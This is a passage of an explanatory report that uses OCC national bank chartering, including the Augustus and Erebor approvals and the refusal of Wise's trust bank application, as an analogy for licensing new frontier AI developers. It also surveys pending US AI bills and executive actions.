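# National bank chartering standards as a model for licensing new AI developers

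## What a national bank charter is and what an entry licence for AI developers would be

A national bank charter is the US government's permission for a company to exist and operate as a bank. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the US Treasury, has granted these charters and supervised the banks that hold them since the Civil War. Its name dates from the decades when national banks issued their own paper money. The National Bank Act of 1864 is still the governing statute.

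The OCC examines a proposed bank's people, plan, money and controls before the bank takes deposits, when there is little to inspect apart from the applicants and their papers. Under an entry licence for AI developers, a government body would likewise examine a company before it trained a powerful model, and could turn it away. The United States has no such licence. Whether it should have one depends partly on how much an examiner can learn about a company that has not built anything yet, and bank regulators have long experience with that question. The chartering rules have nothing to do with AI, though, so the comparison is an analogy and does not hold in every respect.

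### What a charter permits, and why a bank needs one

*Organizing a national bank or Federal savings association*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires anyone who wants to establish a national bank to apply to the OCC and obtain its approval first. The organizers, of whom there must be at least five, may set up the legal entity, raise capital, hire staff and fit out the premises, but they may not take deposits or make loans in the bank's name until the OCC gives final approval and issues the charter.

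A national bank charter allows a full-service bank to take deposits, pay checks and lend money. A special purpose bank limits itself to part of the banking business. The OCC's *Comptroller's Licensing Manual* (2021) gives credit card banks, community development banks and bankers' banks (which serve other banks) as examples. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a special purpose bank must still perform at least one of these three core functions.

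National trust banks are the exception because they need not perform any of the three core functions. They are limited to the operations of a trust company and related activities, mostly holding and managing property for other people. Many have no deposit insurance. The industry calls a newly founded bank "de novo", as opposed to one that somebody buys or converts from a different charter.

Section 21 of the Banking Act of 1933 backs the charter by making it a crime to take deposits from the public without being subject to examination by a federal or state bank regulator. Many companies make loans or transmit payments without a bank charter, usually under state licences, but they may not hold the public's money as deposits.

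The usual argument for screening banks before they open, instead of punishing bad ones later, is that by the time a court could punish anyone, the depositors' money is gone. Depositors hand over money on the promise of getting it back on demand, but they have no practical way to see what the bank does with it. If the bank lends it badly, they are among the last to find out, and a run on one bank can frighten customers of other banks. Deposit insurance has reassured depositors since the 1930s, but it shifted the losses to a common fund, which gave the government another reason to care who opens a bank.

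In brief, the OCC asks whether the organizers are competent and honest, whether the capital is sufficient, and whether the bank has a reasonable chance of making a profit safely. It warns applicants that approval does not guarantee that running a bank will be free of risk for organizers or investors.

### Three permissions from three bodies

A new bank that wants to serve ordinary customers needs three separate permissions, each from a different body, although news reports often treat "getting a bank charter" as one event.

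The OCC's charter gives a bank permission to operate. Deposit insurance comes from a separate federal agency, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which protects depositors up to $250,000 per person, per bank and per type of account ownership. The OCC treats the FDIC's decision as a separate approval, and the organizers of a bank that needs insurance must have it by the time the OCC issues the charter. The two reviews overlap somewhat because the OCC also weighs the risk that a proposed bank would pose to the insurance fund.

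Access to the Federal Reserve's payment systems is a third matter. A bank with an account at one of the twelve regional Reserve Banks, usually called a master account, can settle payments with other banks directly. The Reserve Bank decides whether to open the account, and an OCC charter does not guarantee that it will. A bank without a master account has to send its payments through a bank that has one.

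A company can therefore hold a national charter and still lack insurance, direct access to payments, or both, as is common for national trust banks. An OCC approval reported in a headline may be only preliminary and may cover only the first of the three permissions.

States also charter banks, each under its own statute and through its own banking department. An insured state bank has a federal supervisor too, which is the Federal Reserve if the bank has joined the Federal Reserve System and the FDIC if it has not. The OCC is the main supervisor of a national bank, and federal law overrides (preempts) some of the state law that would otherwise apply to it.

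The analogy is weak here because AI developers would have less reason to want a licence than banks have to want a charter. Only the government can supply insurance, payment access and preemption, so a bank's founder has reasons to seek a charter besides fear of prosecution. An AI company can train and sell a model without such benefits, so a licence would give it little beyond permission to do what it can already do without one.

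### Four instruments that all go by the name of licensing

The companies at issue are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, a standard that rises as models improve. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critical article, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, applies the term mainly to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It adds that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some Chinese companies are also building frontier models.

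The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representative Lori Trahan, defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). It defines a frontier developer as any entity in interstate or foreign commerce that has trained or begun to train such a model.

What might the government do about these companies? People use the word "licensing" for at least four different answers.

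Under registration, the lightest option, a company tells the government that it exists and who is behind it, and the government records this. No official decides whether the company is fit to proceed. The July FRONTIER text would have required registration of "large" frontier developers, those with revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years, and a new Under Secretary of Commerce would have kept a public list of them. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, says this would be the first federal registry of frontier developers and that the companies would have to disclose their ultimate owners.

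Most people in Washington currently use "AI licensing" to mean approval of each model. The government judges a particular model and decides whether the developer may release it, but the company needs no permission to exist, hire staff or train models. The MONITOR Act, introduced by Senator Adam Schiff, would work this way. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the Act as barring the release of any advanced model without prior approval.

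A company must hold an entry licence before it begins the licensed activity. The examiner considers whether the company, given its people, plan and resources, should be doing this kind of work at all.

Under continuing supervision, officials or approved outsiders monitor a company that is already operating, with access to its records and some power to intervene, rather than making a single decision about it. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the Commerce Secretary block a release, so it combines supervision with model approval. The July FRONTIER text would have required each "very large" developer to retain an independent verification organization, a private assessor with access to unredacted material at any time. The Office of Rep. Trahan summary uses the word "license"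 for the government's approval of these assessors, not of the developers.

A national bank charter combines an entry licence with supervision, and the OCC describes its licensing work as a complement to its supervision. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the OCC can block the hiring of any officer or the election of any director for two years after a bank opens, or longer if it sees fit. A bank also needs approval to change the purpose of its charter. But it does not need permission for each loan, because the OCC relies on its initial judgement of the bank and on later examinations to keep lending sound. This is nearly the reverse of the MONITOR Act, under which officials would judge every advanced model and would not have to assess the company.

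Suppose eight researchers leave a large AI company to start their own. The new company has raised $2 billion to train a frontier model but has not yet trained a model.

Under the July FRONTIER text, a new AI company that has not begun a training run would not have to register, because it is not yet a frontier developer. A broader registration law could require the company to file its name and owners on the day it incorporates, but it could start training the same day. A model approval law would not apply to the company until it had a model to release, perhaps a year or more later. By then, staff could be using the model internally and a thief could copy it.

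Under an entry licence, the founders of a new AI developer could incorporate, recruit and write a safety framework (a developer's account of which dangers it will test for and what it will do when it finds them), much as a bank's organizers may prepare to open. They could not begin the training run until an examiner had approved the company. Supervision alone would give a regulator little to do before training began except read the company's plans.

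Only the entry licence requires a decision about this company at this stage. The examiner also has less evidence than under any of the other instruments, because there is no model to test.

### Does federal law require permission to start?

As of 6 December 2026, no US federal law requires a new developer to get permission to develop AI. The founders still need whatever any business needs, such as a certificate of incorporation or a building permit for a data centre.

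The closest thing to an official statement on an entry licence for AI developers is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June. The order told several agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Under section 3(c), nothing in that section of the order authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. This clause applies only to that section, and it concerns models rather than companies. It could not stop Congress from passing a licensing law, and it does not by itself rule out that an older statute already requires a licence.

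Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. On 4 December, Hashim and colleagues counted three serious frontier AI bills: MONITOR, SAFE and a revised FRONTIER Act. All three are still proposals. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Even if Congress passed SAFE, which Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. California, New York and Illinois have their own frontier AI laws, but no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks, according to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). Laws without that requirement are unlikely to make new developers pass a test before they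 enter the market.

Practice has moved further than the statutes, at least for finished models. On 12 June, ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and in July the administration reportedly cleared a general launch. The Center for American Progress calls the result a de facto licensing system. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours technological progress, describes it in much the same way. Axios's *Trump's shadow AI policy* described case-by-case interventions without clear rules, and in August five Democratic senators asked the administration what its standards were (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, *Gillibrand,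 Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). The administration had still not published its voluntary framework by 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what remained unknown, including which models the framework covers.

"De facto licensing" is a fair name for this as long as it is clear that the government is licensing models rather than companies. In each of these cases, officials acted on a particular model from an established company, at or after release, and did not examine any company before it began operating.

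The most recent federal step also concerns companies already in the field. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with a White House task force to form internal safety-monitoring teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and to adopt minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The eight researchers in the example have made no such pledges and could rent the chips and start training tomorrow. Federal officials might well have no reason to ask about their model until it was ready for release.

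## How an application moves from first meeting to opening day

A group that wants to open a national bank can expect to wait well over a year for final approval. *Applicants Race To Secure National Bank Charters* (Stewart, 2026) cites an estimate by Matthew Bisanz, a banking lawyer, that conditional approval takes six to eight months and final approval about another year. The OCC first judges the applicants' plan and, much later, judges what they have built.

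Augustus National Bank, a proposed bank in Dallas, went through most of this procedure in 2026. It grew out of Ivy, a German payments company. Its organizers want it to provide deposit accounts, loans and payment services to cryptocurrency firms, AI companies and foreign financial institutions. This section uses it as an example because much of its paperwork is public.

### From the first meeting to the filing

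Organizers usually start with an informal call to the OCC's licensing staff. The OCC then normally requires a formal prefiling meeting and expects every organizer to attend. Beforehand, the organizers send a short description of the bank, biographies of everyone in the group, the chief executive's name, the proposed amount of capital and a summary of any dealings between the bank and its insiders. FDIC staff may also attend. At the meeting, the OCC explains its policies and goes through the business plan, but nobody makes any decisions. The organizers learn which issues are likely to concern the OCC.

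Organizers apply to the OCC and the FDIC on a shared form. Augustus National Bank's *Interagency Charter and Federal Deposit Insurance Application* (2025), dated 18 December, has one public volume and two confidential ones. The 17 draft policies attached to its business plan cover subjects from lending and liquidity to money laundering and virtual currency. The organizers also sent financial projections, an information technology project plan and descriptions of how customers' money would move through the bank.

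Every organizer, director, executive officer and shareholder with at least 10 percent of the voting stock must normally submit a biographical and financial report and fingerprints, although the OCC can waive this. Under the eCFR's *Rules, Policies, and Procedures for Corporate Activities*, which cover all OCC filings, the agency sends the fingerprints to the FBI for a criminal history check. Applicants must also certify that their papers contain no material misstatements or omissions, and a false certification can lead to criminal penalties.

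Early in the process, applicants publish a notice in a local newspaper, and anyone then has 30 days to send written comments or ask for a hearing. The OCC generally grants a hearing only if it thinks written comments would not be enough. Augustus's notice was due to run in the *Dallas Morning News* the day after the filing.

The OCC's *Corporate Decision #1374* (2026), the approval letter for Augustus, describes two comment letters. Both objected that the public could not see the bank's plan under the Community Reinvestment Act, a law that encourages banks to serve all of their community, including poorer neighbourhoods. The OCC found that the letters raised no significant concern. But the commenters had a point, because the business plan, projections and directors' biographies were also in the confidential volumes, which left outsiders little of substance to comment on.

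### The investigation

After receiving the application, the OCC checks each insider's background and verifies what they reported. It also carries out a field investigation for every bank proposed by an independent group. Examiners interview the organizers, officers and main shareholders. They check whether the group can carry out its plan, whether the executives understand the business, whether the projections are realistic for the market and whether the plan has changed since it was filed. They may also talk to local officials, community groups and the bank's future competitors.

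Examiners mostly test whether applicants understand their own documents. An executive who cannot explain the assumptions behind the loan projections probably did not write them, and an examiner can find that out in an afternoon, before the bank has made any loans.

Examiners can ask for more information at any stage. A few requests do not hurt an application, but the OCC may treat a long series of them as a sign that the organizers do not know how a bank works. The OCC also will not redesign a weak proposal for the organizers.

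The OCC aims to decide within 120 days of receiving a complete application. Augustus waited 141 days from the date of its filing.

### Four possible outcomes

The OCC can approve an application, approve it with conditions, deny it, or return it without a decision. It attaches some standard conditions to every new charter, so a new bank should not expect an unconditional approval.

It may deny an application on any of three grounds:

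- it has a significant concern about the applicant's supervision, legal compliance or community reinvestment;
- approval would conflict with law, regulation or OCC policy;
- the applicant has not supplied information that the OCC asked for and needs.

If the OCC denies an application, it must give its reasons in writing, and the applicant may appeal within the agency or file again later. In 2026 it refused Wise and bunq, two well-known payments and banking companies.

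The OCC returns an application as "materially deficient" when it lacks the information needed to judge it against the legal criteria, so a return is not a decision on the merits. The OCC's *Filing Decision Process* (2026), a two-page bulletin sent to the industry in June, explains how the agency uses this power. Staff will return a deficient application before they do any meaningful work on it. They may also return one later if the applicant's answers to their questions fall short.

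The bulletin's one passage aimed at new banks requires organizers to show that they have defined all products and services "with particularity", including how the bank will put them into operation. They must also have fully defined the accompanying governance, risk management and compliance systems. The regulator would presumably return a business plan that promised only "digital asset services". The organizers would need to specify which assets, for which customers, who would hold the keys to the digital wallets and who would watch for money laundering.

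The line between returning an application and denying it is not always clear. Under the eCFR rules, the OCC may deny an application, return it or treat it as abandoned if the applicant fails to provide requested information. The choice matters to the applicant because the OCC plans to publish every denial but has not promised to publish returns.

The OCC maintains that the bulletin only restates existing practice. The lawyers and consultants Stewart interviewed suspected that it was issued because companies were rushing to file while the administration was friendly to new charters, and some were using AI to write their applications. Max Bonici of the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine paraphrased the message as "Don't give us your slop". This explanation is speculation, and the OCC did not respond to Stewart's interview request. But examiners would recognise one weakness whether or not AI wrote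 the application. Michele Alt of Klaros Group, an advisory and investment firm, said some applications look good on the surface but lack analysis, such as how the bank would fare under different economic forecasts.

### Why approval comes in two stages

Preliminary approval allows the organizers to build the bank, and final approval allows them to open it. The OCC explains the split mainly as a service to applicants, who learn that their plan has passed before they spend heavily on capital, staff and premises. The split also helps the regulator, because by the second stage the OCC can look at working computer systems, signed contracts and money in an account.

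The organizers have 12 months from the date of preliminary approval to raise the bank's capital and 18 months from that date to open for business. If they miss either deadline, the approval expires, and they must return any cash they have collected from subscribers. The OCC rarely grants extensions, and then only for delays outside the organizers' control, such as bad weather or a late building permit.

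The OCC believes that organizers who miss the one-year deadline for raising capital have generally shown that the market does not support the bank. The deadlines also stop organizers from keeping an approval unused while the people and market conditions it was based on change.

Augustus received its preliminary approval on 8 May 2026, so it has until 8 May 2027 to raise its capital and until 8 November 2027 to open. In practice it has less time to open, because the FDIC's approval of its deposit insurance, granted on 4 August 2026, lapses after 12 months unless the bank is established by then or the FDIC extends it.

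During the organization phase, between preliminary approval and opening, the company must put the words "In Organization" after its name on everything from stationery to advertisements. The organizers must tell the OCC promptly about significant changes, such as the loss of a director, a new chief executive or a different way of raising money. The OCC can then let the work continue, add conditions or revoke its approval. It also revokes its approval if it discovers fraud or a material misrepresentation. If the application fails at any point, the organizers bear the cost.

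The last major step is the preopening examination. The organizers request it at least 60 days before their planned opening date, and examiners visit at least 14 days before that date. They check whether the directors and managers are ready, whether the systems work and whether the bank can identify and control its risks. If they find deficiencies, the OCC can postpone the opening until the directors have corrected them. The OCC issues the charter only after this step is complete.

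Some banks finish this phase much faster than the year Bisanz estimates. Erebor Bank, founded by the technology billionaire Palmer Luckey to serve start-ups and wealthy individuals, received its charter less than four months after its conditional approval and opened with $635 million in capital, according to Banking Dive. Dallas Innovates' *Inside Augustus* reported in June that Augustus's president said his bank could open as soon as September, which would have been four months after its approval. *German payment startup is close to launching US bank* (Lucy, 2026) reported that Augustus was still working through its conditions in early August.

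Not every bank with a conditional approval gets to open. Bisanz and Alt recalled that some companies did not receive final approval after President Biden took office. Investors value a preliminary approval highly, but the OCC tells every applicant in writing that the approval is not a contract and does not bind the agency.

The two stages would fit the eight researchers with $2 billion and no model fairly well. An examiner could judge the founders and their plan before they spent the money, then inspect the security of the finished computing cluster before the training run began. The second inspection would produce hard evidence that the first could not. The analogy has a gap, because neither inspection would reveal what the trained model could do, whereas a bank's systems are much the same the day before it opens as the day after.

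### What the OCC required of Augustus

The approval letter for Augustus contains four conditions that continue after the bank opens:

1. The bank must conform its activities and structure, so far as necessary, to the GENIUS Act, the federal law on stablecoins (digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value against a currency such as the dollar), and to any other laws and rules that take effect later. The OCC alone decides whether it has complied.
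2. The bank must give 60 days' written notice before it departs significantly from its business plan, and must wait for the OCC's written statement that it does not object. Material changes to products, services or risk limits all count as significant. This condition lasts for the bank's first three years of operation.
3. For the same three years the bank must keep a tier 1 leverage ratio of at least 10 percent. The ratio compares a bank's most reliable capital, mainly its shareholders' money, with its total assets.
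4. Before it appoints any director or senior executive, including the chief information security officer, the bank must send the OCC that person's details and receive a letter of no objection. This also lasts for three years, and the OCC does not have to answer within 90 days.

The letter also lists twelve requirements that Augustus must meet before it can ask for its preopening examination. For example, the bank must hire an independent auditor and keep its books by standard accounting rules. Its president must sit on the board, its directors must own shares, and the OCC must clear anyone buying 10 percent or more of the initial stock before the purchase. The bank also needs a fidelity bond, which insures it against theft and fraud by its own staff.

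The requirements on systems are more demanding. Augustus must finish all its policies, including those on money laundering, sanctions and credit risk, and have a programme to protect customer information. It must send the OCC a complete description of its final computer systems, with a schematic and a plan for managing their risks, and obtain a written statement of no objection. An independent reviewer must test the electronic banking platform against break-ins, viruses and denial-of-service attacks, and confirm in writing that the defences work. The bank must then obtain every other approval it needs and notify the OCC at least 60 days before opening that it is ready.

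The OCC also required at least $52.5 million in starting capital, after organizational expenses. At a leverage ratio of 10 percent, that sum could support about $525 million in assets, so Augustus will have to raise or earn more capital to grow beyond the size of a small bank.

The approval left much unfinished. The OCC had cleared three directors, but a national bank needs at least five, so Augustus had to find two more. It had not yet filed the application for the subsidiary through which it planned to issue its stablecoin. The rules under the GENIUS Act were incomplete, and the bank still had to join the Federal Reserve System. Davis Wright Tremaine's *OCC Conditional Approval for Augustus Bank, N.A. Signals Path Forward for Stablecoins* also lists access to the Federal Reserve's payment systems as an open question.

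This may seem to conflict with the demand for specifics that the OCC published six weeks later. The two are compatible if the confidential business plan described the stablecoin service in detail and only the law was unsettled, but nobody outside the process can check this. The letter does show how the OCC handles a known uncertainty. It approved the bank and, through the first condition, made the bank responsible for dealing with the unsettled part.

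### Conditions after opening

Erebor's letter makes it easier to tell standard terms from tailored ones. The OCC (2025) imposed three lasting conditions on Erebor. Those on business plan changes and senior appointments are nearly the same as Augustus's, but the required leverage ratio is higher, at 12 percent, and there is no separate stablecoin condition. The FDIC's *Deposit insurance approval order* for Erebor sets the same leverage requirement for the same three years, so both agencies can enforce it.

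For both banks, the OCC extended its control over appointments from the regulation's two-year minimum to three years. This stops a group from winning approval with an experienced team and replacing it soon after opening. The business plan condition guards against a similar switch of activities. Without it, a bank chartered as a cautious lender to local firms could move into riskier business within months, and the OCC's original judgement would no longer apply. After three years, the OCC reviews the bank's stability and may remove or keep the business plan condition.

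If the standard terms are not enough, the OCC can require an operating agreement, a contract that the bank signs with the agency shortly after opening. It can cover growth, capital, liquidity or anything else where the OCC thinks a safeguard is prudent. The OCC can also require a contingency agreement, in which the bank agrees in advance what it will do if it misses its projections, up to selling or liquidating itself at no cost to the deposit insurance fund. Neither the Augustus letter nor the Erebor letter requires either agreement.

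All these terms are legally binding. If a bank breaks a written condition of its approval, the OCC can fine it or take other enforcement action without first proving that the breach harmed anyone.

### The fast track for established banking groups

Some applicants can get preliminary approval without a decision from the OCC. The Code of Federal Regulations allows expedited review for a proposed full-service bank whose sponsor is a holding company that already owns a sound bank. The application is considered preliminarily approved on the 15th day after public comments close or the 45th day after the OCC receives it, whichever is later, unless the OCC intervenes first. If the public notice appears on the day of filing, comments close on day 30 and both periods end on day 45.

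To qualify, the largest bank in the sponsor's group must usually be well capitalized, hold one of the top two examination grades both overall and for consumer compliance, have at least a satisfactory community reinvestment rating and be free of formal enforcement orders. A March 2026 amendment added an easier route for banks with less than $30 billion in assets, which now qualify if they are well capitalized and under no order to improve their financial condition. Examination grades are not part of this second test.

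The OCC can take an application off the fast track if the application raises a significant concern or if the new bank's services would differ materially from those of the group's main bank. The second exception is there because the fast track relies on the sponsor's record. Years of examinations show how the group runs the kind of bank it already owns, but they are weaker evidence of how it would run a different kind.

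Established groups get other concessions. If the sponsor supplies the new bank's financial strength, the OCC may excuse insiders from filing personal financial reports. It may shorten or skip the preopening examination when it knows the sponsor well, and it can waive the separate outside audit. An independent group always gets a field investigation and must wait for an express decision, because the 120 days are a target and applications are not approved automatically when they pass. Augustus chose standard review. Its parent already ran a payments business in Europe but did not own an American bank and had yet to apply to become a bank holding company.

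A similar rule for AI developers would favour companies that are already large. A licensed laboratory could open a new subsidiary in about six weeks by default, while the eight researchers waited months for an answer, even if several of them had built the laboratory's best models. A regulator could defend the rule because it would know more about the laboratory than about the start-up. But it would have to apply the exception for materially different services far more often than bank regulators do, because a laboratory's next model is supposed to do things its last one could not, while a second bank in the same group usually makes the same kinds of loan as the first.

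## Management, past record and risk controls

People who apply for a bank charter have usually managed an organization before, and the OCC relies heavily on their record. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the agency considers whether the organizers know national banking law, whether the proposed managers and directors are competent, and whether they would run the bank safely and soundly. None of these tests has a formula, but the OCC's manual explains them at length. Even a well-known company with millions of customers can fail them, as Wise did when the agency refused its application in July 2026.

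### Honesty, ability and relevant experience

The OCC looks for honesty, general ability and experience with the proposed service, and it treats the three differently. An honest person may be a poor manager, and a good manager may never have run a trust department.

Each organizer must have a history of responsibility, personal honesty and integrity. Under the OCC's manual, bankruptcies and past arrests may reflect poorly on a prospective director, but neither is an automatic bar. The agency also checks for arrangements that would let insiders profit at the bank's expense. An insider may not charge the bank more than an outsider would, and the OCC objects to pay plans that reward growth alone. The bank may not pay anyone a fee that depends on the OCC's decision, and such a fee is generally grounds for denying the charter.

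The OCC judges the organizers' general ability largely as a group. They must show that together they can establish and run a successful bank, so they need not all be bankers. The OCC favours a board that mixes successful business and community leaders with some people who have worked in banking, and it gives credit for experience in other highly regulated industries, such as insurance. It wants directors who will challenge the managers. Directors can learn some of what they lack, but the OCC expects a training plan with dates, including sessions on their duties and the money-laundering rules before the bank opens.

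The experience a manager needs depends on the job and the bank. The regulation calls for managers with ability and experience "relevant to the types of services to be provided". A chief executive should have successfully managed a bank, or served as an officer of a similar financial company, in areas relevant to the new bank's strategy. The OCC will not accept an application that does not name a chief executive. If it finds the chief executive unqualified, it normally denies the application or revokes its preliminary approval.

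Someone the OCC rejects as chief executive of one new bank may be acceptable in another post there, or in the same post at another bank. Candidates for executive posts other than chief executive need not have held exactly that job before, if they can show that they have the knowledge and skills for it. But success in a related business may not be enough. A retailer that has run a credit card programme for years still needs senior managers who can run one as a regulated bank.

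If the organizers have little banking experience, the senior executives must be able to make up for it. A founder with a new idea can therefore hire bankers to carry it out. The rules contain no similar allowance for dishonesty, because each organizer must meet the integrity requirement.

The business plan must show that the organizing group, and any sponsor, understands the laws that apply to the bank and the practices that keep it safe and sound, so the organizers cannot leave familiarity with the law entirely to a compliance officer. The OCC may let strength in one area offset weakness in another, but under the regulation it "will deny" an application that does not meet this requirement.

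Neither the regulation nor the manual gives a one-line definition of a safe and sound bank, but the manual's account of acceptable risk is the most useful guide. The OCC accepts that banks take risks to earn profits. It generally considers a risk warranted if the bank can identify, understand, measure, monitor and control it, and could readily withstand any resulting loss. By this standard, a bank with risky customers may be sound if it understands them and can absorb the losses. Failing to monitor loans may make a bank unsound even if its customers are ordinary.

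### When the sponsor's record replaces the organizers' own

Section 5.20(g)(5) of the Code of Federal Regulations tells the OCC when to look mainly at a sponsor's money, managers and past performance instead of the organizing group's. It applies when the sponsor is:

- an existing holding company;
- a group of individuals who currently work with other banks or savings institutions;
- a group of individuals whom the OCC considers otherwise experienced in banking as a whole, and who have shown that they can work together effectively.

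A holding company that the organizers set up at the same time as the bank does not count, because it has no record and usually brings little money or management of its own. An established company must submit a corporate background report and three years of annual filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve, if it has them.

A strong sponsor often helps the applicant, and a new bank that has one may win approval even in a market with a weak economy or intense competition. But the OCC may deny the application if the condition of the parent company or any affiliate is a matter of supervisory concern, even if the proposed managers are excellent.

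A new bank needs a strong board even if its parent company has a good record. The OCC expects the bank's directors to act mainly in the bank's interest, free of undue influence from the parent, when they hire managers and approve audit programmes and risk policies. If the directors simply carried out the parent's instructions, the bank would have little protection against the parent's mistakes.

The OCC also judges the people and the business plan together, because a team that is strong enough for one plan may be too weak for another. Retired farm lenders might be well suited to opening an agricultural bank in Iowa, but their experience would count for much less if they proposed to hold cryptocurrency for hedge funds, however sensible that plan looked by itself.

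Under the regulation, a poor plan also reflects badly on the ability of the group that submits it, and the OCC generally denies applications that have one. A single defect can therefore count more than once. For example, an unrealistic earnings forecast casts doubt on whether the capital is sufficient and on the forecasters' judgement.

### The controls a bank must have before it opens

When organizers apply, most of the bank's controls exist only as descriptions and draft policies. By the preopening examination they must be real.

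The OCC sorts the risks a bank must manage into seven categories: credit, interest rate, liquidity, price, operational, compliance and strategic risk. It does not prescribe one risk management system for all banks, and it accepts simpler arrangements at a small bank with simple products. But the staff who manage risk must work independently of the staff who take it, so a loan officer's sales target should not influence the person who reviews the loan. Examiners look at written policies, the procedures that put them into practice, the staff, and the audits and reports managers use to check whether the system is working. A deficiency in one of these can make the whole system deficient.

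Internal audit checks whether the other controls work. It has to cover the reliability of the bank's financial information, the protection of its assets and the detection of errors. A small new bank may use periodic independent reviews, or an outside firm, in place of its own audit staff. The OCC also normally requires an annual external audit for the first three years. The first must take place within 12 months of opening and cover the period since the bank became a legal entity, so that it includes the organizers' spending before the bank opened.

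Compliance covers fair lending, privacy, advertising, economic sanctions and money laundering. The money-laundering rules come mainly from the Bank Secrecy Act, which requires financial companies to keep records of transactions and report suspicious ones to the government. A bank's programme must be in writing, and the directors must approve it and note the approval in their minutes. The OCC lists five minimum elements:

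- internal controls that keep the bank in compliance from day to day;
- independent testing of the programme;
- a qualified person, or several, in charge of it;
- training for the staff who need it;
- a procedure for establishing who each customer is.

A bank is responsible for securing its own and its customers' records, even when another company stores them. An online bank must explain how it will confirm the identity of customers its staff never meet and how it will detect fraud.

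Many new banks buy much of this from outside suppliers or from other companies in their group. Those banks must have a programme for checking suppliers before signing contracts and monitoring them afterwards, and the OCC reviews that programme at the preopening examination. The OCC may also examine the work a supplier does for the bank. The bank's directors remain responsible for the result even when a supplier does the work.

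### Evidence from a company that has not operated

When a bank has no operating history, the OCC looks at what its managers did in earlier jobs and how its sponsor has run other businesses. If an executive post is still vacant, the OCC temporarily accepts a thorough job description. The organizers must also investigate their chief executive's background and should send the OCC the results. For outsourced work, they submit the contract and details of the supplier's finances and years in business.

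The organizers also have to submit an alternative business strategy explaining what they would do if growth, deposits, interest rates or costs turned out very differently from the plan. It should include a realistic way of raising more capital. The document is useful to an examiner because a group that has thought only about success will have little to say about what it would cut first or who would put in more money.

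Documents can show that the organizers understand a control, and tests can show that it works at the time, but neither can show that staff will keep using it properly for years. Software may correctly flag a suspicious transfer during a trial, but the bank needs many real customers before anyone can see whether employees investigate the alerts and file their reports on time. Before a bank opens, the main evidence of how staff will use its controls is a record at an earlier company, which is where Wise had a problem.

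### Wise applies for a trust bank

Wise is a London-based payments company that lets people hold and send money in many currencies. According to Wise, it served about 19 million people and businesses in its 2026 fiscal year and moved more than $240 billion across borders. It operates in the United States through a subsidiary, Wise US, which holds money transmission licences in 48 states. In June 2025 Wise applied to the OCC to open Wise National Trust, a national trust bank in Austin, Texas.

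*Corporate Decision #1381* (2026), the OCC's letter refusing the application, describes a new bank that would have offered multi-currency accounts with debit cards, processed payments for its customers, its affiliates and other financial institutions, and provided fiduciary services (managing property or money for someone else's benefit). Most of Wise US's customers would have moved to it. Wise relied at the time on many other banks to move money in the United States, and it hoped the new bank would get a Federal Reserve master account and make its American business cheaper to expand.

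On 9 July 2025, less than a month after the filing, Wise US became subject to a public consent order with regulators from California, Massachusetts, Minnesota, Nebraska, New York and Texas. It agreed to pay $4.2 million, or $700,000 to each state. The order is very unlikely to have surprised Wise. Radical Compliance's *State-Level AML Enforcement Gets Wise* (2025) traces it to a routine examination that began at the start of 2024, and the text from the Commonwealth of Massachusetts shows that the states negotiated it jointly with the company.

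The findings were more serious than the size of the penalty suggests. According to OCC officials, Wise US had weaknesses in how it investigated and reported suspicious activity, and it had filed some reports late. The officials also cited concerns about the accuracy of its transaction-monitoring data. They said it had not arranged independent reviews of its programme often enough and had been slow to correct problems that earlier examinations and internal audits had found. American Banker's *Wise fined $4.2 million for multistate compliance lapses* places the deficiencies between July 2022 and September 2023.

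The order required Wise to re-examine accounts it had closed, improve its reports and customer data, and hire an independent third party to verify the corrections. Wise also had to send the states quarterly progress reports for two years, according to Finextra's *Wise hit with $4.2 million fine by multiple US states*.

This was the second public order against Wise US in six months. In January 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) ordered the company to pay a $2.025 million fine and about $450,000 to harmed customers, partly because it had overcharged at least 16,000 people for using its prepaid card. The CFPB later amended that order, and the OCC did not cite it when refusing the charter.

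### Why the OCC refused

The OCC refused the application on four grounds on 21 July 2026, more than a year after Wise filed it. Pizzolato (2026), in *How Wise's OCC rejection creates demand for bank AML experts*, calls this the agency's first public denial of a charter to a financial technology company, after more than two dozen charter approvals that year.

1. **Compliance with the law.** Wise National Trust planned to adopt the money-laundering controls of Wise US and other affiliates and to depend heavily on them. The OCC could not conclude that the bank's programme would work until Wise had corrected its existing deficiencies and strengthened its controls across the whole group. The organizers had also not adequately addressed key weaknesses in the programme they proposed for the bank.
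2. **Familiarity with banking law.** The OCC considered the organizers part of the long-standing failures at Wise US. It also held against them that they had not chosen directors and managers with enough experience of money-laundering rules.
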